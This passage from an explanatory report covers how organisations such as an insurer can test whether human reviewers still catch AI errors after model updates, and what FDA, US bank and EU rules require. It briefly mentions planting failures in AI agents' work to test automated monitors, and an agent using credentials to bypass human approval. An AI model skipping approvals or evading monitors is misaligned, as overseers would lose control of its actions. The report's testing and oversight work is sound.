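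That forecast assumes that handlers will catch the new model's errors of each type as often as they caught the old model's. A replay also depends on the recorded answers, which can favour the old model. If 22 of its errors got past the handlers, the records list 22 wrong payouts as correct. The replay then scores the old model as right on those claims, and a new model that calculates the right sum as wrong. Someone who can't see which model gave which answer should therefore judge every claim on which the two models disagree.

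Accuracy in a replay is also a poor guide to staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a result from Chatrath and colleagues' READY method in which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. To get 76% of cases right, one system needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other needed them to review 29.6%.

The insurer can test the new model on current claims by running it in parallel with the old one, often called shadow mode. Every live claim goes to both models, but handlers see only the old model's draft, and only that draft can lead to a payment. The insurer learns how well the new model performs, how often it refuses and how long its answers are. This is possible only while the provider still offers the old model, so the insurer has reason to start soon after a retirement notice.

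Parallel running also saves judging time, because people can compare the models by judging mainly the claims on which they disagree. In the earlier compatibility example, exactly one of the two models was right on 120 of 1,000 claims, the new one on 80 and the old one on 40. If the models were equally good, those 120 would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 80 to 40 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. People should also check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree, because two models often make the same mistake.

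Neither method has a handler review the new model's drafts, so neither can measure the catch rate. The insurer could ask a few handlers to review the drafts as an exercise, but they would know that no customer's money depended on it.

### Planting errors in the queue

Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly. They should come from the new model's own mistakes, since errors copied from the old model would test handlers on problems they may no longer face. The insurer can proceed as follows:

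1. Collect errors that the new model made in the replay or the parallel run, keeping the mix of types.
2. Place them in the ordinary queue at a low rate, looking like any other draft.
3. Mark them in the payment system, so that nobody receives money if a handler approves one.
4. Count how many the handlers correct, separately for each type of error.
5. Tell the handlers afterwards which ones they missed.

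Suppose handlers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors. The catch rate in the test is 80%, but another 50 errors might have given a different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the interval is (0.838 ± 0.117)/1.077, or about 67% to 89%. An insurer that needs a catch rate of at least 75% can't tell from this test whether its review achieves that.

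The interval also treats the 50 results as independent. If five handlers saw ten errors each, and some handlers are more careful than others, the results carry less information. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same handler, the 50 errors give about as much information as 26 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 61% to 91%.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If handlers miss none of 60 seeded errors, the highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible is about 5%, found by solving (1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05. The "rule of three" approximates this by dividing three by the number of cases. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites the classic paper on the problem, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983).

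Detecting a change takes more errors than estimating a single rate. The number needed in each period is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

In this formula, *p* and *q* are the catch rates before and after the update, and *m* is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The insurer needs 82 seeded errors in each period to detect a fall from 80% to 60%, and more than 290 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. With only 20 errors in each period, it would detect the larger fall just over a quarter of the time.

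These numbers are hard for a small team to reach. An insurer that seeds 20 of its 1,000 monthly claims with errors needs more than four months to get to 82, and the provider may have released another model by then. Seeding all 82 in one month would add more errors to the queue than the new model's own 60, making errors more common than usual and so easier to catch. A separate test session has the same drawback, as the mammogram experiment showed.

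Seeded tests tend to overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the insurer can plant only errors that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, add that people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend adding the seeded flaws before the automated checks, not just before human review. Suppose an insurer plants 100 errors and an AI checker flags 80 of them. Handlers catch 76 of the flagged errors but only five of the 20 unflagged ones. The whole process misses 19% of the errors, but the insurer would have measured a miss rate of 5% if it had planted errors only in flagged drafts.

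Few organisations seem to publish results of tests of their human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report that Apollo has planted failures in AI agents' work to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors. They know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Other industries have long used tests with known answers. US clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose correct results only the assessors know.

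### What airports have learned from fake threats

Many airports test their screeners with threat image projection, which adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener detects one of these threats, they learn immediately that it was fake. The system measures detection, shows screeners threats more often, and gives them feedback that the job otherwise lacks. In the EU, many screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

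Some of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images to test baggage screeners look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their European airport and judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 8% when the software projected the threat into a bag and 65% when it projected it onto loose items in a tray.

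Screeners at the airport detected 88% of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would find, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the rate useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test. An insurer's catch rate could be too high for the same reason, as handlers might easily recognise a seeded claim that a colleague wrote by hand. The insurer could therefore have more confidence in a change in the rate than in the rate itself, provided that the seeded errors stay equally realistic.

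According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), some airports received new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012 that were incompatible with the projection software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) switched projection off on those machines for an extended period, so it had no such measure of how screeners coped with the new equipment. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results. GAO recommended that TSA make sure airports submit their data. An insurer whose seeding tool depends on one model's output format could lose its measurements in the same way when the model is updated.

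The people who run a test can also distort its results. TSA used staff and local volunteers to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, then hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding people the screeners wouldn't recognise.

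Planting errors may also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four experiments on probes similar to the fake threat images shown to airport screeners. Among other things, the experiments test whether the probes' benefit extends to targets that look different from them and whether it depends on feedback. If planted errors keep handlers alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

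### Checking approved claims again

A second review finds errors that the first one missed. The insurer draws a random sample of finished claims, and a second handler works out the payout from the original documents. She shouldn't see the AI's draft or the first handler's decision, or she may accept the same mistake. A third person settles any disagreement. The sample should include claims that the first handler changed, since some of those changes will have been wrong. If a fallback model answers some requests, the insurer should sample those claims separately.

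*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, used this kind of blinding. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 2,245 records as relevant or irrelevant. Two of the authors then screened 385 of them without seeing the model's labels or each other's decisions. The model had kept all but one of the records that both authors kept, or 99.1%. This figure assumes that their shared decisions were correct, so a relevant record that both wrongly rejected would not count against the model.

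The second reviewer will also miss errors. If she finds seven in 1,000 approved claims, and she catches 70% of the errors in seeded tests, the true number is closer to ten.

Few errors escape a good process, so the samples have to be large. The insurer accepts up to five wrong payouts in 1,000 claims and found three in its spring test. If the test covered 1,000 claims, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.8 in 1,000, so the result doesn't show that the review is valid. If the insurer had found 12 errors in 4,000 claims, which is the same rate, the upper limit would be 4.9 in 1,000, which is within the rate it accepts.

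### Sampling what the filter removed

When a triage threshold decides which cases people review, most unseen errors are among the cases that skipped review. Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts documents for a lawsuit by relevance and people read only the ones marked relevant. They have people read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

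Even with a low elusion rate, a review can miss many relevant documents. The law firm Sidley summarises a US case involving the company Deal Genius, in which a sample of almost 2,400 discarded documents contained two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. About 660,000 documents had been discarded, so the court-appointed official calculated that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could be as high as about 2,000.

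The elusion rate also doesn't reveal what share of the relevant documents the software found. Lawyers call that share recall:

recall = found / (found + elusion rate × size of the discarded pile)

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 discarded documents includes three relevant ones. The elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) is then between 0.06% and 0.81%, or 60 to 810 missed documents in a pile of 100,000. If the software had found 4,000 relevant documents, its recall (the share of all relevant documents that it found) would be between 83% and 99%. If it had found only 400, the same sample would give a recall between 33% and 87%.

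ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only discarded documents can overstate recall, and advises also sampling the documents that people have already coded. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to widely used legal software, recommends sampling all documents. People's coding also needs checking, because the software treats human reviewers' decisions as correct when lawyers validate the instructions they have given to an AI model. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation in Review Center* states that this process "does not check for human error".

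An audit of a much larger filter shows that a sample with no errors can prove little. For *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of tests for language models, software filtered more than a million records down to 14,767. The author then checked random samples without seeing the software's labels.

| Group of records | Size | Sampled | Belonged in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not retained at the start | 980,323 | 200 | 0 |
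| Excluded after reading the abstract | 131,525 | 50 | 0 |
| Undetermined after reading the abstract | 25,079 | 100 | 1 |
| Included | 14,767 | 100 | 99 |

Finding no missed records among 200 checked is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%, by the rule of three. In the largest group, that rate would mean about 14,700 missed records, almost as many as the survey included. The true number is probably much smaller, and the paper states that its counts are not estimates for the whole population. Likewise, an insurer that checks 200 claims that skipped review and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate among all such claims is probably below 1.5%.

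A second model can point people to the most suspicious discarded cases. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening methods all discarded the same 209 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them, and a reassessment found that 11 were clearly irrelevant and two deserved a closer look. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can't show how many there are, because nobody checked the other 196 records. An insurer that runs a second model over its unreviewed claims still needs to check a random sample to estimate the total number of mistakes.

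### Comparing reviewers with and without the AI

An organisation can tell whether its process meets the standard of doing no worse than unaided people only by comparing the two. The insurer randomly selects some claims for handlers to process without an AI draft. Someone who doesn't know which claims had a draft then judges all the results. The selection is random because a manager might choose the easy claims.

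The comparison takes many cases if errors are rare. Telling a 5% error rate from a 3% one requires about 1,500 claims in each group. A small insurer could instead use a fixed set of claims with known answers, some of them difficult. Half of the handlers would do the first half of the set with the AI and the second half without it, and the other handlers would do the reverse. This compares each handler's work with and without the AI, and both conditions include the hard claims. However, handlers may try harder in a test than at work.

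The unaided group can also be too weak a baseline. If years of AI use have eroded the handlers' skills, they will do poorly without it, and a mediocre process will look good by comparison. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers regularly practise unaided and that organisations periodically measure how many seeded faults they catch without help. An insurer that recorded its handlers' error rate before it introduced the AI can also use that rate as a baseline.

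*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without such comparisons. At Headway, a US company with a network of 80,000 mental health providers, ten auditors, all licensed therapists, check whether the notes from patients' first appointments meet 13 requirements, such as recording any history of trauma. From April to July 2025 they reviewed 9,711 notes unaided. In August and September they reviewed 2,677 notes while seeing a pass or fail recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4 for each requirement, with a short explanation.

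The average review time fell 8%, from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes. The share of requirements that auditors passed rose by only about 2%, but for individual auditors the change ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The largest shifts were on requirements where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. For example, auditors passed far fewer treatment plans as evidence-based, and passed more notes on trauma history and self-harm history.

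McLeod and colleagues can't tell whether these changes were improvements. Details of past trauma may be scattered through a note, so the AI may have helped auditors find what they used to overlook. The auditors may also have deferred to it. Nobody independently judged the notes, and the AI's advice had partly shaped the auditors' ratings, which are normally the standard for judging the AI. If auditors defer to the AI, their agreement makes it look more accurate than it is.

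The timing adds further doubt because the notes, the mix of patients or the auditors' instructions may have changed between July and August, and the auditors knew that the AI was new. The analysis also didn't fully account for each auditor contributing thousands of ratings. McLeod and colleagues recommend randomly varying who sees the AI's advice, showing it only after the auditor has made a judgement, and having people judge disputed cases without knowing who decided what. Headway could have left a random tenth of the notes without AI advice after the launch and had outside experts rate some notes from both groups.

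### Making permission depend on the test

Two frameworks from 2026 make such tests a condition for using an AI system. *ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) is a set of guidelines for researchers who use AI to review scientific literature, where a model may decide which of thousands of papers are relevant. The researchers first label a pilot set of papers themselves, including some they know belong in the review, some likely exclusions and some borderline cases. They then compare the AI's decisions with their own, and the result determines what the AI may do.

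| Situation | What the AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Rank or label papers | They screen the papers first |
| Moderate trust | Recommend exclusions | They check every exclusion until the AI finds a share of relevant papers that they set in advance |
| High-stakes review, such as one that supports medical guidelines | Act as a second reviewer or sort papers | They decide what to exclude |

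The permission covers only the model version, prompt and collection of papers used in the test. If any of these changes, the researchers rerun the known papers before relying on the AI again. They also log important failures, such as a relevant paper that the model missed. An insurer could use such a log as a source of errors to seed.

Moghaddam and Alipour developed ARISMA from existing research and consultations with 21 specialists, but they haven't shown that teams using it produce better reviews. Its required tests compare the AI's judgements with people's but don't measure how many of the AI's wrong exclusions people would catch. A team could therefore meet the requirements even if its reviewers approve whatever the AI recommends.

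VITAL, Burugupalli and colleagues' framework for AI agents in drug development, requires a test of the human review. Organisations score a system's risk before counting any protection from that review. The score multiplies the system's autonomy, on a scale from one to ten, by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to understand and how much they could affect patients. A system that suggests how to rescue a trial with too few participants scores 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7, which counts as high risk even though people must approve every action.

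VITAL's test of human review checks whether a fault is still visible, and whether the reviewer can still object to it, at the point where she is supposed to step in. An insurer with a system like Nemo could plant the fault in an early step, for example by making the weather agent look up the wrong town, rather than putting a wrong sum in the final summary. If every handler approves the claim, the summary is probably hiding the fault, and more training for the handlers won't help. For higher-risk systems, Burugupalli and colleagues recommend retesting human review after material changes.

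VITAL's risk scores depend on illustrative factors, and when Burugupalli and colleagues tried smaller ones, three of their four example systems dropped to a lower risk category. They have not yet shown that the framework finds faults that other methods miss. They plan a study of 12 to 18 months, with three to five systems at AstraZeneca and the clinical research company IQVIA. They also suggest applying VITAL before and after deliberate changes, such as a new model version, with assessors who don't know which changes should matter. The framework would create needless work if the assessors demanded new tests after every trivial change, and would give false reassurance if they demanded none after an important one.

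## Which model changes should trigger a new test, and what do regulators require?

A full test of human reviewers can take longer than a model stays current. An insurer that plants 20 errors a month needs more than four months to detect a large fall in the share its handlers catch, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. So the insurer needs a rule for deciding which model changes require a full test and which require only a quick check.

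### Matching the test to the change and the harm

The name of a change is a poor guide to its effect. British police chiefs changed no software when they raised the confidence threshold for face matches, yet most searches then returned no possible match. A new model version, by contrast, might hardly alter an insurer's drafts. The insurer can deal with this by replaying recorded claims after every change it knows about and letting the results decide whether to test its handlers as well. It should test them if the replay shows any of the following:

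- The new version errs on claims the old one got right, and does so more often than the old one did when run twice.
- The errors have shifted towards types that handlers usually miss.
- Drafts have become much longer, or the model no longer mentions missing documents and similar problems.
- The same cut-off now sends handlers a different set of claims.

The harm an escaped error can do should also affect the size of the test. The table shows one way to combine the two.

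| What changed | If an escaped error is cheap to put right | If it does serious or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt or a source document | Replay | Replay, with a blind judgement of every changed answer |
| A score cut-off | Check of a sample of cases that now skip review | The same check, before the change takes effect |
| The model's version | Replay, then a test with reviewers if the results call for it | Parallel run and a test with reviewers before release |
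| The model itself, or the fallback model | Parallel run and a small test with reviewers | Full test with reviewers before release |
| The provider's safeguards | Count of refusals and fallbacks before and after | The same count, and a test with reviewers on the fallback model's drafts |
| The screen, the reviewers or their workload | Planted errors in the ordinary queue | Full test with reviewers |

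A replay can't detect the changes in the last row, because it involves no reviewers. If the insurer cuts its claims team by a third, the model's answers stay the same, but the catch rate may fall. Test results also go out of date when nobody has knowingly changed anything, so the insurer should set a maximum interval, such as a year, between tests of its handlers.

### When a full test is worth its cost

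A test pays for itself if:

p × d × m > c

Here *p* is the chance that a change has made the reviewed process worse, *d* is the extra harm per month if it has, *m* is the number of months before anyone would notice without a test, and *c* is the cost of the test.

Suppose a full test costs AUD 12,000 in staff time and a replay costs AUD 1,000. Suppose also that one update in five lets 14 more wrong payouts through each month, as in the earlier example of the model with subtle errors, and that the insurer would take four months to notice. If each wrong payout costs AUD 200, skipping the test costs an average of 0.2 × 14 × 200 × 4, or AUD 2,240 per update. A full test costs more than that, but a replay is worthwhile if it catches at least 45% of the bad updates. The full test becomes worthwhile when a wrong payout costs more than about AUD 1,070.

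This calculation assumes that the full test finds every bad update. It also counts only what the insurer pays, so it omits the money a customer loses by accepting too small a payout. A cancer-screening programme could use the same reasoning to rank its updates, but few people would accept a financial reason for not testing.

If the provider releases six versions a year and a full test takes six weeks, testing every version would take 36 weeks and cost AUD 72,000. Adopting only every third version would take 12 weeks and cost AUD 24,000, plus the replays. The insurer would go without some improvements, and it can skip versions only while the provider still offers the one it is using. A six-week test fits within the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises but not within the 29 days Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the insurer should test a likely replacement before it receives a retirement notice.

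### Introducing a new version, and going back

A staged release limits the damage from an update that passed its tests but fails in use. If the insurer sends 5% of its 1,000 monthly claims to the new model, a bad update can affect at most 50 customers in the first month. But if the model makes six errors in every 100 claims, those 50 claims will contain only about three errors. That is far too few to show how many errors handlers miss, so a staged release doesn't replace a test for a small deployer.

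The insurer would do better to pick a few handlers at random and give them only the new model's drafts than to spread those drafts across everyone's queue. The chosen handlers can then learn where the new model fails, and the insurer can compare their results with their colleagues'. If the drafts go to everyone, each handler has to work with two models at once and may not notice which one wrote a given draft.

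Before the release, the insurer should write down which results would make it go back to the old version, because people who have spent weeks on an upgrade may find reasons to keep it. Going back is possible only while the provider still runs the old version. It doesn't undo payments already made, so the insurer has to recheck a sample of the claims that the faulty version handled. The insurer also needs to tell its claims handlers about the switch back, since some of them will have adjusted to the new model by then.

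The most useful retraining material is probably the claims on which the two models disagree, along with the right answers, as the lava game experiment suggests. The notice announcing the update to handlers should also describe what has got worse.

Some old approvals should also expire when the model changes. Suppose a manager decided last year that claims under AUD 100 could skip review whenever the weather agent confirmed a storm, because the old model almost never got these wrong. That permission should end because it was based on the old model's record. An individual approval has a different problem if the software can alter the item between the handler's click and the payment.

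### Suspending an agent until it passes again

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) proposes a register of a bank's AI agents that also controls which of them may run. When the provider changes an agent's underlying model, or when the agent's standing instructions change, the register would immediately suspend the agent and discard the record of its normal behaviour. The agent could run again only after passing a new set of tests.

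The tests depend on a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score, up to 20, rises with the number of tools an agent has and the damage they could do. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

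| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded test runs needed | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| Check for a new underlying model | Hourly | Daily | Weekly |
| Check for changed instructions | At every use | Daily | Weekly |
| Bank may waive the retest | No | No | Not ruled out |

A serious weakness of the score is that it assigns the lightest tests where the bank relies most on human reviewers, and it doesn't measure whether they catch errors. One example agent, which executes trades without review, has an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, so it scores 35.2 and falls in Tier 1. If a person had to approve every trade, its autonomy would drop to 1 and its score to 11.2, which is Tier 3. No agent with full human approval can score more than 14, however much harm it could do. VITAL, the framework for AI agents in drug development, avoids this problem by scoring risk before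 counting any protection from human review.

The tests use software to convert the agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers, average them and raise an alarm if later reasoning drifts too far from that average. People have to mark at least 10% of the sample reasoning as acceptable, but the tests don't measure whether the staff who approve the agent's work would catch its mistakes. The method also needs written reasoning, which a provider may restrict, as Anthropic does.

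Suspension is most useful when a change arrives without notice. With a pinned version and enough warning, a bank can test the new model while the old one keeps working. Otherwise, suspension sends the work back to people. If an insurer ran ten agents on one model, a single release by the provider could stop all ten, and the handlers may be out of practice at processing claims themselves. One agent's failure can also stop others. When one agent failed in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 connected agents, the register also blocked the six that depended on its output. The simulation used artificial data and no language model, so the proposal has no evidence yet from a working bank.

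### Binding an approval to what the reviewer saw

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, October 2026) deals with approvals that no longer match the action they are supposed to authorise. They point out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the item she approved, the evidence she saw or the rules in force at the time. An AI agent may also hold the password for the final action, which would let it skip her approval.

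In their design, only a small separate program holds the password. Before it carries out an action that nobody can reverse, it checks four conditions:

1. The steps the system actually took included the required approval.
2. The reviewer decided under the version of the rules that governs this action.
3. The item is identical to the one she approved, including any edits she made.
4. If the system is reusing an earlier decision, the rules and the case match, and the earlier reviewer still has the authority to approve it.

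Suppose a handler approves AUD 250 for Laura's spoiled food on Monday, and on Tuesday an update makes the payout agent recalculate the sum as AUD 450 before the payment goes out. The payment no longer matches what the handler approved, so the program blocks it and requires a new decision.

Under this design, a new model doesn't automatically cancel old approvals. The program checks the version of the rules, which cover such things as who may approve an item and what evidence they must see, but the proposal doesn't list the model that produced the item as one of these things. This does no harm for a single item, because the same payout on the same evidence is equally right or wrong whichever model wrote it. But a standing permission to skip review depends on how often the model is right, so an insurer that adopted the design should name the model in its rules. A model change would then create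 a new version of the rules, and the old permissions would lapse.

Bindschaedler and colleagues used 271,035 recorded decisions to test how far old decisions can replace new ones. In the "reuse" columns of the table, the system repeated an earlier decision only when the case matched exactly under the study's definition. The last two columns add automatic rules, such as allowing documentation changes without review.

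| Recorded decisions | Reviews avoided by reuse | Share of those where the person had decided differently | Reviews avoided with rules added | Share of those where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,056 on code written by AI agents | 0.9% | about 4% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| 236,532 on machine translations | 16.8% | about 32% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| 1,447 on writing suggestions | 72.0% | about 38% | 72.0% | about 38% |

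The translation rule did even worse on the extra reviews it avoided, where people had decided differently about 63% of the time. The rule let short passages through if they passed checks on terms and structure, but those checks couldn't detect clumsy phrasing. Even exact repeats got a different decision about a third of the time in translation and writing, which suggests that much depended on taste or on context outside the record. Claims decisions are probably more consistent, because a policy either covers spoiled food or doesn't.

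These results come from old records rather than a working system, and none of the records showed whether the reviewer had the authority to approve. The design also provides no way to check whether an approval was right, so a handler who approves everything without reading it would satisfy all four conditions.

### Do the rules test the model or the review?

Regulators could ask for a test of the model, a test of the people who review its work, or both. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes its approach to medical devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). US bank supervisors describe theirs in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The EU has its AI Act, and the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises on human review.

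| | Who it concerns | Test of the model after a change | Test of the review after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Makers of AI medical devices who choose to have a plan | Yes, against criteria set in advance | Only if the change raises a question about use |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Advised, when the bank sees fit; not for generative AI | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, after a "substantial modification" | No, but duties on design and staffing |
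| ICO advice | Organisations that make significant decisions about people | Advised as part of regular monitoring | Advised as regular monitoring, not tied to a change |

### The FDA's plan for changes

The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before it sells a significantly changed version. Under a law of 2022, the maker can get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

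1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance it should reach, how often updates will come and whether they are automatic.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

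A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance gives examples of changes that may qualify, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

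In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as the model still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The maker can release an update that meets these conditions without a new application. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise that, the maker has to apply again because the plan didn't cover prediction.

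The maker has to compare each update with both the previous version and the original device, because small losses can add up. If each update were allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity against the one before, five updates could lose five points without any of them failing. If an update fails its pass mark for reasons the maker can't resolve, the maker doesn't release it.

The guidance isn't binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that having a plan is optional. But a maker with an authorised plan must follow it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device will generally be in violation of the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

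The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users the device has a plan for updates, and that these may change its performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that the maker explain how users will learn of each change and, where appropriate, train them. Its questions for makers include whether users will see the version when they review an output, whether they can refuse an update, and whether there are criteria for returning to an earlier version. It also asks whether the maker will rerun past patients' data on the new model and pass on any differences that matter for care.

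But telling users about an update doesn't test how they will work with it. The FDA asks whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users need to work with the device, and how "clinical usability" may need attention. Tests on stored data can't show how nurses will respond to an update with fewer false alarms, though a maker could reasonably argue that such an update needs no test with users. Nurses might respond faster to alarms they trust more, or they might check patients less often between alarms.

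A plan also suits a device built on another company's language model less well. The FDA recommends that a plan list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, and the maker can't describe a release that its supplier hasn't announced. In an August 2026 discussion paper on devices with generative AI, the FDA recognised that a device may change through its underlying model, prompts or guardrails, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers might have to monitor the supplier's model as well as their own product.

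The possible tests in the discussion paper include tests on past patient data, shadow deployment, judgement by clinicians and a study with new patients, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Only the study with new patients could readily show how clinicians behave when they use the device for real decisions. The discussion paper sets no requirements, and comments on it closed on 19 October.

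### SR 26-2 and the gap for generative AI

SR 26-2, joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, took effect in April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks' use of models since 2011. It advises banks to validate a model, meaning to check that it performs as expected, usually before they first use it. The timing of later validation depends on factors such as how often and how much the model changes. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it tells the people concerned about the model's limits and adds controls, such as closer monitoring.

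These principles fit a process with human review quite well. The regulators advise banks to validate software they buy, even if the vendor keeps its code secret, and to compare a model's outputs with what happened later. They also want people with the expertise, independence and standing to challenge a model. But these people challenge the model as a whole, not each output, and the guidance doesn't ask banks to measure how many errors staff catch in daily work.

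The guidance creates no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI. A bank that changes the language model behind its loan summaries therefore has only a general reminder to choose suitable controls, without the validation advice that applies to changes in a statistical credit-scoring model.

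The excluded models are the ones most likely to change without the bank deciding to change them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), an April bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, said the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, which is a step well before any new rule.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that deploys it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend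 its use and report it if it may present a serious enough risk.

Article 43(4) covers changes. A high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system is on the market or in use that meets both of these conditions:

- The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
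- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider had assessed it.

Article 14 is one of those requirements, so the wording suggests that an unplanned update could be a substantial modification if it makes a system harder to oversee, even if it also makes the system more accurate. An example might be a new model that stops reporting unreadable documents. In practice, a provider is more likely to check accuracy, which it already measures, than whether reviewers can still spot the errors.

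Planned changes do not require a new assessment. The Act states this expressly for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act gives less detail about what the documents must contain and often requires no outside reviewer. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

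Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment. This could apply to a recruitment agency that replaced the model inside a screening tool it had bought. It probably wouldn't apply to Laura's insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims for spoiled food.

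Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a system already on the market when the rules begin generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. This gives some owners a reason to postpone a major update or describe it as minor.

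Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The definition alone doesn't make clear whether a routine new release of a language model counts as a substantial modification, so an organisation with a real case should check whether the Commission has adopted the guidelines.

None of these articles requires anyone to measure a catch rate. A deployer could meet Article 26 by appointing qualified people, training them and giving them the power to object, and still not know how many of the new model's errors those people miss. The duty to monitor comes closest to requiring this measurement, but what the deployer must monitor depends on the provider's instructions.

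### The UK regulator's advice

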